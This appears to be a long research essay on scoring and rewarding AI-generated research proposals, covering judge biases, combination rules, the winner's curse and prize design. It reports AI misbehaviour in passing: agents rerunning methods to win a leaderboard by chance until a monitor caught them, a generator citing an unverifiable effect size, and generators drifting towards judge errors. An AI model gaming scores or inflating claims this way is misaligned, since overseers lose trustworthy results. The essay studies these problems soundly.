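The researchers compared ideas rated by the same scientist. An extra point of probability raised willingness to adopt an idea by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. An idea therefore needed about 2.6 more points of novelty to offset a one-point drop in probability. Social scientists gave probability a weight of 0.27, while scientists in biology and medicine gave it 0.33.

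Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, even among ideas with equal ratings. They rated such ideas as more feasible and more probable, but less novel. This may be partly justified, because they had finished their studies and knew roughly which hypotheses had held up. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas, although they rated the quality about the same. Willingness to adopt therefore measures something besides quality, and using it as a reward would push the generator towards what the raters already believed.

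The study also found that non-reasoning models, which answer without working through intermediate steps, gave very similar hypotheses for the same paper, while reasoning models gave a wider range. Every system was less likely than the human authors to propose a null hypothesis, such as that a treatment has no effect. The models tested, including GPT-4o and o3, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

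AI judges did not reproduce the scientists' ratings well. Bao and colleagues asked three language models to rate the ideas, and no correlation with the scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35. The models mostly gave scores in the upper middle of the scale. The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, on the human ratings. Given two ideas that the same biologist had rated, it identified the more novel one 69% of the time, the more probable one 67% and the more feasible one 62%, compared with 50% by chance. The low accuracy on feasibility is a problem for some scoring rules, which depend heavily on that score.

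### When the judge has to use the idea

In *The Creativity Contest*, Bol, LaViers and Sandvik asked online workers to invent attention checks, the questions that catch people who fill in surveys without reading them. They told some contestants that fellow workers would judge the ideas, and others that the judges would be people who regularly run surveys on such workers, in effect their managers.

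Contestants' ideas were more useful and no less novel when managers, rather than peers, were to judge them. Participants submitted more ideas on average when the judges were peers. When rating an idea's overall creativity, managers gave usefulness 2.7 to 4.2 times as much weight as peers did. The researchers' explanation is that managers, unlike peers, have to put the ideas into practice. In the same experiment, offering ten $10 prizes instead of one $100 prize lowered novelty by about 8%, in line with what Graff Zivin and Lyons found in Mexico.

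Usefulness differs somewhat from feasibility, since almost any attention check is easy to carry out. But the result suggests a risk in relying on overall scores. A developer who asks a judge for a single creativity score leaves the weighting to the judge, and a different judge may weight the criteria differently. Separate scores for each criterion let the developer set the weights, provided the developer has a sensible rule for combining the scores.

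### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose a judge gives three proposals the following scores out of 10 for novelty and feasibility.

| Rule | A (9, 4) | B (6, 6.5) | C (3, 9) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 13 | 12.5 | 12 | A |
| Product | 36 | 39 | 27 | B |
| Minimum | 4 | 6 | 3 | B |
| Feasibility of at least 7, then the highest novelty | Fails | Fails | 3 | C |

A sum lets one criterion make up for the other at a fixed rate. With novelty $N$, feasibility $F$ and a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the score is

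$$S = wN + (1-w)F$$

A wins if $w$ is above 5/11, or about 45%, and C wins if it is below. At exactly 5/11 all three tie, which is the best B can do. Each step from C to B and from B to A gains 3 points of novelty and loses 2.5 points of feasibility, so the three proposals lie on a straight line and any other weighting favours one end of it. A developer who wants balanced proposals may therefore be unable to get them by adjusting the weights.

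Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If novelty scores range from 2 to 9 and feasibility scores only from 6 to 8, novelty will decide most comparisons. The developer can correct this by standardising the scores for each criterion separately before adding them, as GDPO does.

The product makes sense if novelty stands for a proposal's value if it works and feasibility for the chance that it works. If a feasibility score of 4 means a 40% chance, then A is worth 3.6 on average, B 3.9 and C 2.7. Few judges' scores are accurate enough to read this way. The product also depends on where the scale starts. If the judge added 10 to every score, the order by sum would stay the same, but A would beat B by product, 266 to 264.

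A sponsor who can carry out several proposals may also prefer A. If two independent proposals like A each have a 40% chance of succeeding, at least one succeeds 64% of the time, and the better result is worth 5.76 on average. The average for two proposals like B is 5.27, though B is still the better choice for a sponsor who can fund only one project.

Using the lowest score as the total suits criteria that can't compensate for each other. If a clinical trial has no way to recruit patients, a more original hypothesis won't make up for that. The drawback is that a proposal scoring 10 and 6 ties with one scoring 6 and 6.

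With a feasibility threshold, the level of the threshold determines which proposal wins. A wins if the threshold is at most 4, B wins if it is above 4 and up to 6.5, and C wins if it is above 6.5 and up to 9. No proposal passes a threshold above 9. Small judging errors can also change the result when a proposal is near the threshold. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 point, B, with a feasibility of 6.5, passes a threshold of 7 about 31% of the time.

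The rule also affects how much training encourages or discourages the proposals that don't win. The next table shows the GRPO advantages if A, B and C form one group. Under the threshold rule, a proposal earns its novelty score if it passes and 0 if it fails.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Product | +0.39 | +0.98 | −1.37 |
| Minimum | −0.27 | +1.34 | −1.07 |
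| Threshold | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |

B wins under both the product and the minimum, but the product also makes the adventurous A more likely, while the minimum makes it less likely. The threshold gives A and B the same reward, although B fell only half a point short. A developer could soften the threshold by subtracting a little reward for each point below it.

### Lotteries and enthusiastic reviewers

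Some rules deal with doubtful judgements by giving reviewers less influence. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weakest proposals and accept the clear winners, and the funder draws lots among the rest. This stops a small penalty for novelty from deciding the result, though it doesn't favour novel proposals. Suppose a novel and a conventional proposal both deserve a 6, but reviewers take 1 point off the novel one. If the funder accepts anything above 5.5, only the conventional proposal gets the money. If the funder instead draws lots among all proposals scoring between 4.5 and 7, the two have equal chances.

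The lottery wouldn't help the novel proposal if reviewers penalized it more heavily. If they took off 2.67 points, the difference Boudreau and colleagues estimated between the two ends of their novelty ranking, the proposal would score 3.3 and not enter the draw. The funder could let reviewers exclude only proposals that can't be done, but reviewers would again have to judge feasibility fairly.

In training, a developer can get the same effect without drawing lots by giving every proposal in the middle band the same reward. Random rewards would also treat those proposals equally on average, but they would add noise to every update.

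Another rule lets a proposal through if one reviewer is enthusiastic about it. A proposal that scores 7 from all five reviewers has a higher average than one that scores 10, 9, 6, 4 and 3, which averages 6.4, but the second proposal wins if only the highest score counts. This rule favours proposals that divide reviewers, so it favours novelty only if Carson and colleagues are right about how reviewers respond to novel ideas.

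Allowing a single reviewer to champion a proposal also lets more mistakes through. Suppose each reviewer wrongly gives a top score to a mediocre proposal 5% of the time. With five reviewers, 23% of mediocre proposals will get at least one top score. With 14, the average number in the medical school experiment, 51% will. A funder can limit these mistakes by allowing each reviewer to champion only one proposal per round.

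Rewarding a generator during training with the highest score from several AI judges would push it towards whichever judge gives high scores most easily. Using the highest score is safer when choosing among finished proposals. A mixed rule might be better still, requiring only one enthusiastic judge for novelty but a majority to agree that the work can be done.

### What the rules do in training

In September 2026, *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* introduced AI Night-Scientist, a system that uses one rule for novelty and another for feasibility. Its generator receives only the title of a US National Science Foundation award and takes up to five actions. It can search for papers, stage a debate between imaginary experts, challenge a common assumption, write a draft or stop. For each of the first three, it also chooses a creativity level. A level 1 search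 stays close to the title, while a level 5 search looks in distant fields.

The reward pipeline breaks the finished proposal into separate ideas and experimental plans. GPT-4.1 scores each idea from 1 to 5 for novelty and relevance and each plan for feasibility, with a related paper for comparison in the case of novelty and feasibility. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{3}\left(\bar{N} + F_{\min} + \bar{V}\right)$$

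where $\bar{N}$ is the average novelty, $F_{\min}$ the lowest feasibility and $\bar{V}$ the average relevance.

Taking the minimum feasibility score is reasonable because one impossible phase can ruin a project. If four phases score 5, 5, 5 and 1 for feasibility, the average is 4, but the minimum is 1. Averaging novelty scores is more doubtful, since it penalises a proposal that surrounds one striking idea with routine work. A proposal with novelty scores of 5, 2, 2 and 2 averages 2.75, which is lower than one that scores 3 in every phase.

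Using the lowest phase score for feasibility gives only limited protection against infeasible proposals, because that score is then averaged with those for novelty and relevance. A proposal with 5 for novelty, 5 for relevance and 1 for feasibility earns 3.67, while one with 3.5, 3.5 and 3 earns 3.33. Using the lowest score also tends to lower the scores of proposals with more phases. If the judge's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of half a point, the lowest of three equally feasible phases scores 0.42 too low on average, and the lowest of five scores 0.58 too low. The generator could therefore raise its score slightly by planning fewer phases.

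The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with GRPO on the 4,414 awards and tested them on 491 others. They compared each model-written proposal with the reconstructed plan of the funded project. GPT-5.1 judged which was more original, and SciJudge, a model trained to predict citations, judged which would have more impact.

| Generator (8B model unless stated) | Wins on predicted impact | Wins on originality |
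|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one draft | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Trained, creativity level changes only the randomness of the text | 11.5% | 19.8% |
| Trained, only searching and writing | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| Trained, all actions but no creativity levels | 24.9% | 46.6% |
| AI Night-Scientist | 29.9% | 56.3% |
| AI Night-Scientist with an extra reward for its steps | 26.2% | 61.6% |
| AI Night-Scientist, 14B model | 33.2% | 68.7% |

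Training raised originality far more than predicted impact. Even the 14B model lost two thirds of the comparisons on impact, although this was a hard test because GPT-5.1 wrote the reference plans with access to the results. The comparison between versions suggests that more random text is a poor way to get original proposals and that telling the generator how to depart from convention works better. Two human experts checked a sample of the comparisons, and GPT-5.1 agreed with them on originality about 72% of the time.

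The experiment leaves the main question about the reward open. The researchers did not measure feasibility in the test, so the more original proposals could have been harder to carry out. They also did not train a version that averages feasibility instead of taking the minimum, so we cannot tell whether taking the minimum helped.

The extra reward in the second-to-last row goes to steps that explore new ideas and contribute to the final proposal. It raised originality by 5.3 points and lowered predicted impact by 3.7, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap for both, so these differences could be due to chance. One example fits a trade-off. For an award on online lectures, the standard version proposed an AI agent that interrupts a recording with questions and hints. The version with the extra reward proposed planting deliberate errors for students to find, which is more original, but its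 proposal also cited a retention improvement of 3.5 standard deviations that nobody could verify.

*EvoIdeator* (2026) puts feasibility ahead of novelty. A judge model answers nine yes-or-no questions about each proposal. The five primary questions are whether the proposal builds on existing work, is feasible, states a clear problem, deals with risks and has a sound method. The other four cover layout, writing, length and innovation, so novelty counts for no more than keeping to the length limit.

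The reward is meant to be lexicographic, which means that secondary criteria count only once the primary ones are met. If a proposal meets $P$ primary and $S$ secondary criteria, the published formula is

$$r = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \ge 4 \\ P + S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This scoring rule does nearly the opposite of what its designers intended. A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7, while one that meets all nine earns only 5. If the first proposal met one more primary criterion, its reward would drop from 7 to 4. A developer could avoid this by giving 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one, so that all four secondary criteria together would be worth less than one primary criterion.

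*EvoIdeator* trained Qwen3-4B with this reward and with written feedback that the model used to revise its drafts. It tested the model on 96 topics, using a different judge than in training.

| | Meets the feasibility criterion | Meets the innovation criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, first draft | 9% | 21% |
| Trained, first draft | 19% | 32% |
| Untrained, after feedback | 25% | 41% |
| Trained, after feedback | 31% | 47% |
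| Gemini 3 Flash, after feedback | 53% | 60% |

Feasibility and innovation rose together, though most of these figures have a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. Feedback helped more than training did. The trained model was more innovative than the untrained one, and Gemini, which had no such training, did better on both criteria. These results don't fit well with the explanation in *EvoIdeator* that its model's weak innovation is an expected trade-off of putting rigour first.

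The flaw in the formula may have limited the model's improvement but did not prevent it. After feedback, the model's proposals met about 3.2 of the five primary criteria on average, up from 2.7 for the untrained model and just below the threshold at which the secondary points disappear.

### Where the trade-off comes from

A trade-off between novelty and feasibility can be inherent in the ideas. Some proposals are as novel as they can be for their level of feasibility, and making them more novel requires untried methods. Most proposals from a weak generator are far from this limit. *EvoIdeator*'s small model could improve on both criteria because it started with many poor drafts, and the workers in the attention-check contest made their ideas more useful without making them less novel.

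Judges' familiarity with an idea can also create an apparent trade-off between novelty and feasibility. In the ratings that Bao and colleagues collected, an idea's resemblance to a scientist's own work raised its feasibility score and lowered its novelty score. This would push the two scores in opposite directions even if novel ideas were just as easy to carry out as familiar ones.

Their trained judge gives a rough idea of how strongly the two ratings conflict. The researchers trained one version on novelty ratings alone and then tested how often the idea it preferred was also the more feasible one. The answer was 45% of the time in biology, 49% in chemistry, 46% in social science and 41% in medicine. If the ratings were unrelated, the figure would be about 50%. If they were exact opposites, it would be between 34% and 38%, given how often this judge is right about novelty. The conflict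 thus looks partial in most fields and strongest in medicine. (This assumes that the judge's errors have nothing to do with feasibility, and chemistry supplied only 3% of the papers.)

The scoring rule can then exaggerate a mild conflict between novelty and feasibility. With proposals like A, B and C, raising the novelty weight from 44% to 47% changes the winner from the most feasible proposal to the most novel. A developer who saw only the winners might conclude that the generator can't write anything in between, even though it wrote B.

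These explanations imply different remedies, and a fairly cheap experiment could help separate them. One group of judges would rate a set of proposals for novelty, and another would rate the same set for feasibility. If the two sets of ratings conflicted less than when the same judges give both, part of the conflict would come from each judge's overall impression. Using separate groups would not remove errors that both groups share, such as a belief that unfamiliar methods rarely work.

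Some errors in a proposal can be found only by trying it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 research ideas, each already carried out by its authors, with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who read only the final text preferred the untested version in ten of the 26 pairs. Letting the judge look up related papers did not prevent this.

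## Should the reward follow a judge's opinion or the result?

A sponsor can reward a proposal as soon as a judge has read it, or wait until somebody has carried it out. Relying on the judge's opinion costs far less. But a sponsor who picks the highest-scored proposal will usually overestimate its value, even if the judge's scores are right on average.

### Why the top-scored proposal disappoints

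Suppose the true quality of 100 proposals has a standard deviation of 1, and so does the judge's error. The proposal with the highest score is probably good, but the judge has probably overrated it. On average, its score is about 3.5 above the mean, while its true quality is only about 1.8 above. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win the auction.

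A sponsor can correct for the curse by shrinking each score towards the average. Let $s$ be a proposal's score, $\mu$ the average score, $\sigma_q$ the standard deviation of true quality and $\sigma_e$ that of the judge's error. If quality and error follow normal distributions, the expected quality of the proposal is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(s-\mu)$$

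The fraction is the shrinkage factor. For the top-scored of 100 proposals, with $\sigma_q = 1$, it gives:

| Judge's error (standard deviation) | Shrinkage factor | Apparent lead over the mean | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

Real grant reviews seem to be near the bottom of this table. If two reviewers make independent errors of the same size, the correlation between their scores equals the shrinkage factor. In Yusuf's study of British grant applications, that correlation was 0.24. If one such reviewer scored each of 100 applications, the top application's score would be about 5.1 above average, but its true quality would be about 1.2 above average.

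Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change the order, so the top-scored proposal still has the highest expected quality. The correction matters when the sponsor compares the winner with something else, such as its cost. If a project must be 2 points above average to be worth the money, one with a raw score of 3.5 above average seems worth funding, but a corrected score of 1.8 shows an expected loss. The correction can also change the order when the judge knows some fields better than others. If the error is 1 for familiar topics and 2 for unfamiliar ones, a familiar proposal scoring 2 above average has an expected quality of 1.0, while an unfamiliar one scoring 3 has only 0.6.

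GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so shrinking all the rewards in a group by the same factor has no effect. A developer who knows that the judge is unreliable on certain prompts would have to give those prompts less weight in training instead.

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. Averaging the scores of four judges who each have an error of 2 reduces the error to 1, which raises the winner's true lead from 1.1 to 1.8. If the four judges share half of the error variance, the lead rises only to 1.3, and adding more judges can't raise it above about 1.4. Carrying out the proposal can expose a mistake that every judge makes.

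### AI ideas before and after execution

Stanford researchers have tested how well experts' opinions of AI-written ideas hold up once somebody tries the ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared AI and expert ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. A program removed near-duplicates, leaving about 5% of the ideas, which the model then ranked in a Swiss tournament. Forty-nine experts wrote one idea each. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing their source. They rated the top-ranked AI ideas as significantly more novel than the experts' ideas.

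For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from either the AI system (24) or an expert (19). The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the data set but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

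| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the experts' on all four measures. The experts' ideas ended with higher scores, but the difference could be chance when each idea counts once (p = 0.175 for the overall score). The difference is significant if all 181 reviews are counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but leaves open whether the experts' ideas were better.

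Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. Those who saw the finished project could check whether it did, and they noticed missing comparisons, poor choices of metric and high computing costs. One AI idea had impressed reviewers with its plan to have native speakers rate the model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the substitution. Human evaluations were replaced in this way for six AI ideas and no expert ideas. Leaving out those six does not change the conclusions, so most of the fall has other causes.

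The winner's curse may be one of them, since the AI ideas had won a large tournament and the experts' ideas had not. But Claude ranked the ideas in that tournament, and the first reviewers scored them separately. The winner's curse would inflate the reviewers' scores only if they and Claude tended to overrate the same things.

The scores before execution were generally poor predictors of the scores afterwards. For AI ideas, higher excitement beforehand even went with somewhat lower excitement later. A developer using the first set of scores would have rewarded the AI ideas over the experts' by about 0.8 points overall, and one using the second set would have preferred the experts' ideas by about 0.6. (These ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned only prompting, so the size of the drop may be different for newer models and other fields.)

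### Can AI models predict what experts prefer?

If experts' opinions are an unreliable guide, a model that imitates them will be unreliable too. Even imitating them is difficult, as Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found in *TASTE*, a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

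Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs. None of the others did clearly better than chance. Even Fable 5's result may be partly luck, because it is the highest of 19 scores. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the best of 19 models guessing independently should also reach about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to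 58% when it scored each proposal alone. It was the only model that improved in both settings.

Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. They also found that the models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points, but in a test of only 18 pairs.

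Some models approve nearly every proposal. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the older open model Llama 3.3 70B accepted every proposal that experts considered sound, but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the unsound proposals, but also about a quarter of the sound ones. A prompt can therefore change how strict a judge is, but strictness alone doesn't make it good at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

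*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers' opinions, which they formed in ten minutes of reading and discussion per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources for a considered judgement. In the researchers' discussions, about 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts that an experiment could test, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, which no experiment can settle.

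### When a test can decide

AI systems do much better when an experiment scores their ideas. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each behaviour already had public tests. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the same behaviour for up to 48 hours in a repeating cycle:

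1. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. It proposes a training method and writes a short paper describing it before seeing any result.
3. It trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five tests and rejects any method that clearly damages general ability.
5. The agents see the score on a shared leaderboard and try again.

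A method's score on each test is the share of the possible improvement it achieves, so raising a result from 60% to 70% scores 25%. The program combines these scores with a geometric mean. A method that scores 40% on one test and 10% on another gets 20% overall, and one that leaves even one test result unimproved gets 0.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human idea.

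This comparison favours the agents. They could learn from each result and try again, whereas the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed. The best AI method was the highest-scoring of about 150, so its score is inflated, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If all 150 had been equally good, the top one would still have scored about 2.6 standard errors too high. In 26 cases, a monitor caught agents rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

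A fresh test removes this inflation, because the luck that put a method at the top of the leaderboard is unlikely to repeat. Chen and colleagues kept one test per behaviour hidden from the agents. The leading methods beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests, which is good evidence that they work. The hidden tests don't measure how far these methods beat the human ideas, since that comparison used the original tests.

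Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses finding that AI now exceeds a human expert baseline at directing its own research. Their own benchmark compares AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. On this benchmark, the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

In the experiment with the ten behaviours, people had likewise chosen what to work on and how to measure it. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that these choices are the part of safety research that remains when AI takes over everything with a measurable score. Somebody must still decide which scores are worth raising. Some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a score.

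### What prizes for results have achieved

Sponsors have paid for results for centuries, usually through inducement prizes, which they announce in advance to encourage work on a problem. The best historical evidence comes from English farming. According to Challenge Works' summary, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) studied the awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered between 1839 and 1939. They matched 15,032 competing inventions to British patent records. Doubling the number of awards brought in 33% more entrants, and patenting also rose.

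The researchers found no sign that the increase came from inventors moving out of other fields into those with prizes. Because the society might have offered prizes in fields that were already booming, the researchers also looked separately at categories that received prizes in a fixed rotation, and the effect remained.

Medals had a greater effect on patents than cash did, probably because buyers took a medal as a sign that a machine was good. This suggests that the value of a result depends on who trusts it. Farmers could trust the society's awards because inventors had entered actual inventions, not plans. The evidence on modern prizes is much weaker. Challenge Works notes that few studies have convincingly estimated what would have happened without the prizes.

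Paying only for a measured result also gives people a reason to neglect whatever isn't measured. Galasso, Mitchell and Virag (2018), another study in the Challenge Works guide, model an invention with some features that a sponsor can specify and others, such as ease of use, that it can't. In their model, inventors competing for a cash prize put too little work into the features the sponsor can't specify. Letting the winner keep the patent helps, because customers will pay for features that the contest rules left out.

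Something similar happened to the small models that Chen and colleagues' agents trained. The agents were not rewarded for preserving general ability beyond a required minimum. The winning methods lowered the models' scores on an instruction-following test for all ten behaviours, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The minimum was too loose to reject any of these methods, because the test was so small that such losses could be chance.

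### Why early failure should not always cost anything

Rewarding results too soon can discourage new approaches. The economist Gustavo Manso argued this in *Motivating Innovation* (2011), using a model of a worker who can rely on a known method or try a new one and learn from what happens.

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise it succeeds only 10% of the time. The worker has two rounds. Somebody who tries the new method first will continue with it after a success and go back to the known method after a failure. The chances of success are then:

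| | Known method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 50% | 42% |
| Second round | 50% | 62% |

Trying the new method is worthwhile over both rounds, with 1.04 expected successes compared with 1.00 for the known method. A sponsor who pays for success in the first round still leads people to choose the known method. Paying for success in the second round encourages them to explore, because failing early doesn't reduce their reward. Manso shows that the best way to motivate exploration is to tolerate or sometimes even reward early failure, and to pay for long-run success. This is difficult with people because an early failure may also result from laziness.

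The same arithmetic applies to a generator. If training rewards each proposal by the result of its first trial, the new approach gets an average reward of 0.42 and the known one 0.50, so the new approach becomes rarer. To tolerate early failure, a developer could give a proposal that fails its first trial an advantage of zero instead of a negative one. Training would then no longer discourage hopeless ideas, so this rule should probably apply only to proposals a judge has already found plausible. Nobody seems to have tested it.

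### What it costs to wait

In their experiment, Si and colleagues paid the researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so carrying out and reviewing each idea cost about $2,900, not counting computing. Reviewing only the written idea cost about $50. At these prices, carrying out and reviewing one GRPO group of eight proposals would cost about $23,000 and take up to three months, and a training run needs a great many groups.

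The delay also causes a problem in training. By the time a result arrives, the generator may have changed so much that it would rarely write that proposal, so reinforcing it would achieve little. A developer can still use the late result to correct the judge, which then scores new proposals.

Results also depend partly on luck. In the Stanford experiment, one researcher carried out each idea, and a good idea may fail because of a bug or an unsuitable data set. The shrinkage formula applies to results too, with $\sigma_e$ now measuring the luck in carrying out the work. If luck plays a large part, a single result could be less informative than the average of several careful reviews.

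Where computers can do the experiments, automation makes it more practical for developers to train generators directly on the results. Chen and colleagues spent about $4 an hour to run each agent, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers, and each trial took 30 minutes of training. But clinical trials and field studies will still take about as long as before.

### Small trials and payment in stages

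A sponsor can use a judge's cheap opinions to choose a few proposals to test. Suppose the proposals' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the judge's error has a standard deviation of 2, and a small trial's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the sponsor tests the judge's top ten of 100 proposals and picks the one with the best trial result, its true quality will be about 2.0 above average, compared with 1.1 when relying on the judge alone and 2.2 when testing all 100.

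The method depends on small trials predicting full-scale results. The trials did this fairly well in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where methods selected in 30-minute runs also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the researchers warn that harder failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and a short trial would miss them.

With human applicants, the sponsor can also split the payment between a promising proposal, a completed trial and the final result. Manso's argument suggests paying for a well-run trial even if the outcome is negative. Otherwise applicants will propose trials they already expect to succeed.

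Another way to save money is to carry out only a few proposals, chosen at random. As Challenge Works describes, the economist Michael Kremer (1998) suggested a similar scheme for buying patents. The government holds an auction to find out what a patent is worth, then pays the inventor that amount plus a mark-up and lets everybody use the invention. To give bidders a reason to bid honestly, it occasionally sells the patent to the highest bidder instead.

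A developer could use forecasts in place of bids. Several people or models would predict the result of every proposal, and the generator's reward would be their combined forecast. The developer would carry out perhaps five in every hundred proposals and score the forecasters on those. These should be chosen at random, because a developer who tries only the most promising proposals never finds out which good ones the forecasters rated poorly.

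### Rewarding predicted impact

Results can also come from the record of past research, which takes fewer resources. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* describes a reward model trained on about 35,000 computer science papers. The model takes a research goal and an idea, without the findings, and predicts which of five classes the paper's citations per year fall into. The lowest class is for papers with almost no citations, and the highest is for those with at least 40 a year. The model picks the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing, and 90.6% of its predictions are at most one class away.

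The researchers then used its predictions as the reward for an idea generator. They compared the generator's ideas with past ideas for the same research goal, and the share that counted as impactful rose from 30.7% before training to 51.7% afterwards. No one carried out the new ideas, so the measure is still an opinion about their impact, though one based on what other scientists later used.

Citations are a poor measure of value. They depend on how many people work in a field, so an average paper on a popular topic can get more than the best paper on a rare disease. Comparing ideas for the same research goal reduces this problem, but methods go in and out of fashion, and a reward model trained on papers from 2010 to 2024 will give higher scores to methods that were popular in those years. Citations also depend heavily on how the experiments turned out, which can't be determined from the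 text of an idea.

Not every attempt to predict citations has worked. *TastyBench* tested whether leading models could tell which of two papers would gather citations faster, and found them quite bad at it. The paper also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

Published papers are also incomplete as training data for a reward model. They include weak work that nobody cited, but few projects that failed so badly that no paper came of them, so the model may have little basis for recognising a plan that can't work. Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the outcomes of carrying out ideas instead. The data would have to include the failures that journals rarely publish, and a sponsor who carries out randomly chosen proposals would collect those failures along with the successes.

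## How do proposers game the judges?

Even a fairly accurate judge becomes less reliable once proposers gain from its mistakes. Without gaming, the judge's errors fall on good and bad proposals more or less at random. Proposers who game the judge tailor their proposals to the errors that raise scores. People usually do this on purpose, but an AI proposal generator can do it without intent, because training reinforces whatever earned a high score, whether or not the judge was right.

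### Tailoring, persuasion and exploitation

A proposer can please a judge without gaming. If a foundation cares about rare diseases and an applicant therefore proposes to study one, the applicant is tailoring the proposal honestly, and the foundation gets something it wants. An applicant who leaves a study unchanged but describes it more vividly is using persuasion. Clear writing helps a judge see what is good about a plan, so persuasion becomes gaming only when the wording promises more than the plan can deliver. Exploitation relies on a flaw in the scoring, for example when a judge counts references without checking that they exist.

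A developer can test for persuasion by rewriting a proposal in plain language without changing its content. If the score drops, part of the original score came from the wording. The developer can test for exploitation by having a second judge score the proposal under the same instructions. This test is less conclusive, because different scores may only reflect the judges' different preferences.

The data behind *TIGER*, which tailors ideas to one researcher's taste, show that tastes can differ widely. Two PhD students and three AI models each rated 2,000 research ideas. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings ordered pairs of ideas the same way as Haiku 92% of the time, but it matched one student only 54% of the time and the other 46%. Reward models trained on either student's ratings matched the other student about 75% of the time. A student shown ideas tailored to Haiku might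 therefore think they came from a faulty judge.

### How people have gamed contests

Some contestants improve their chances before they have produced anything. TopCoder, the programming platform, ran software design contests that publicly listed everyone who had registered, along with their skill ratings. Contestants could register without having to submit. Archak (2010), in *Money, Glory and Cheap Talk*, found that strong designers registered early and that this kept other strong designers away.

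| Rated entrants | Contests | Highest-rated registered first | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 153 | 92 | 77 |
| 3 | 130 | 67 | 43 |
| 4 | 79 | 37 | 20 |

For each extra point in the highest rating among those already registered, the next person to register was rated about half a point lower. Archak cautiously estimates that a 700-point rating advantage was worth about $95 in a contest with a $1,000 first prize. The advantage did not improve the winning design and may have made it worse, since designers scored 6 to 8 points higher out of 100 when their toughest opponent was rated 1,000 points higher.

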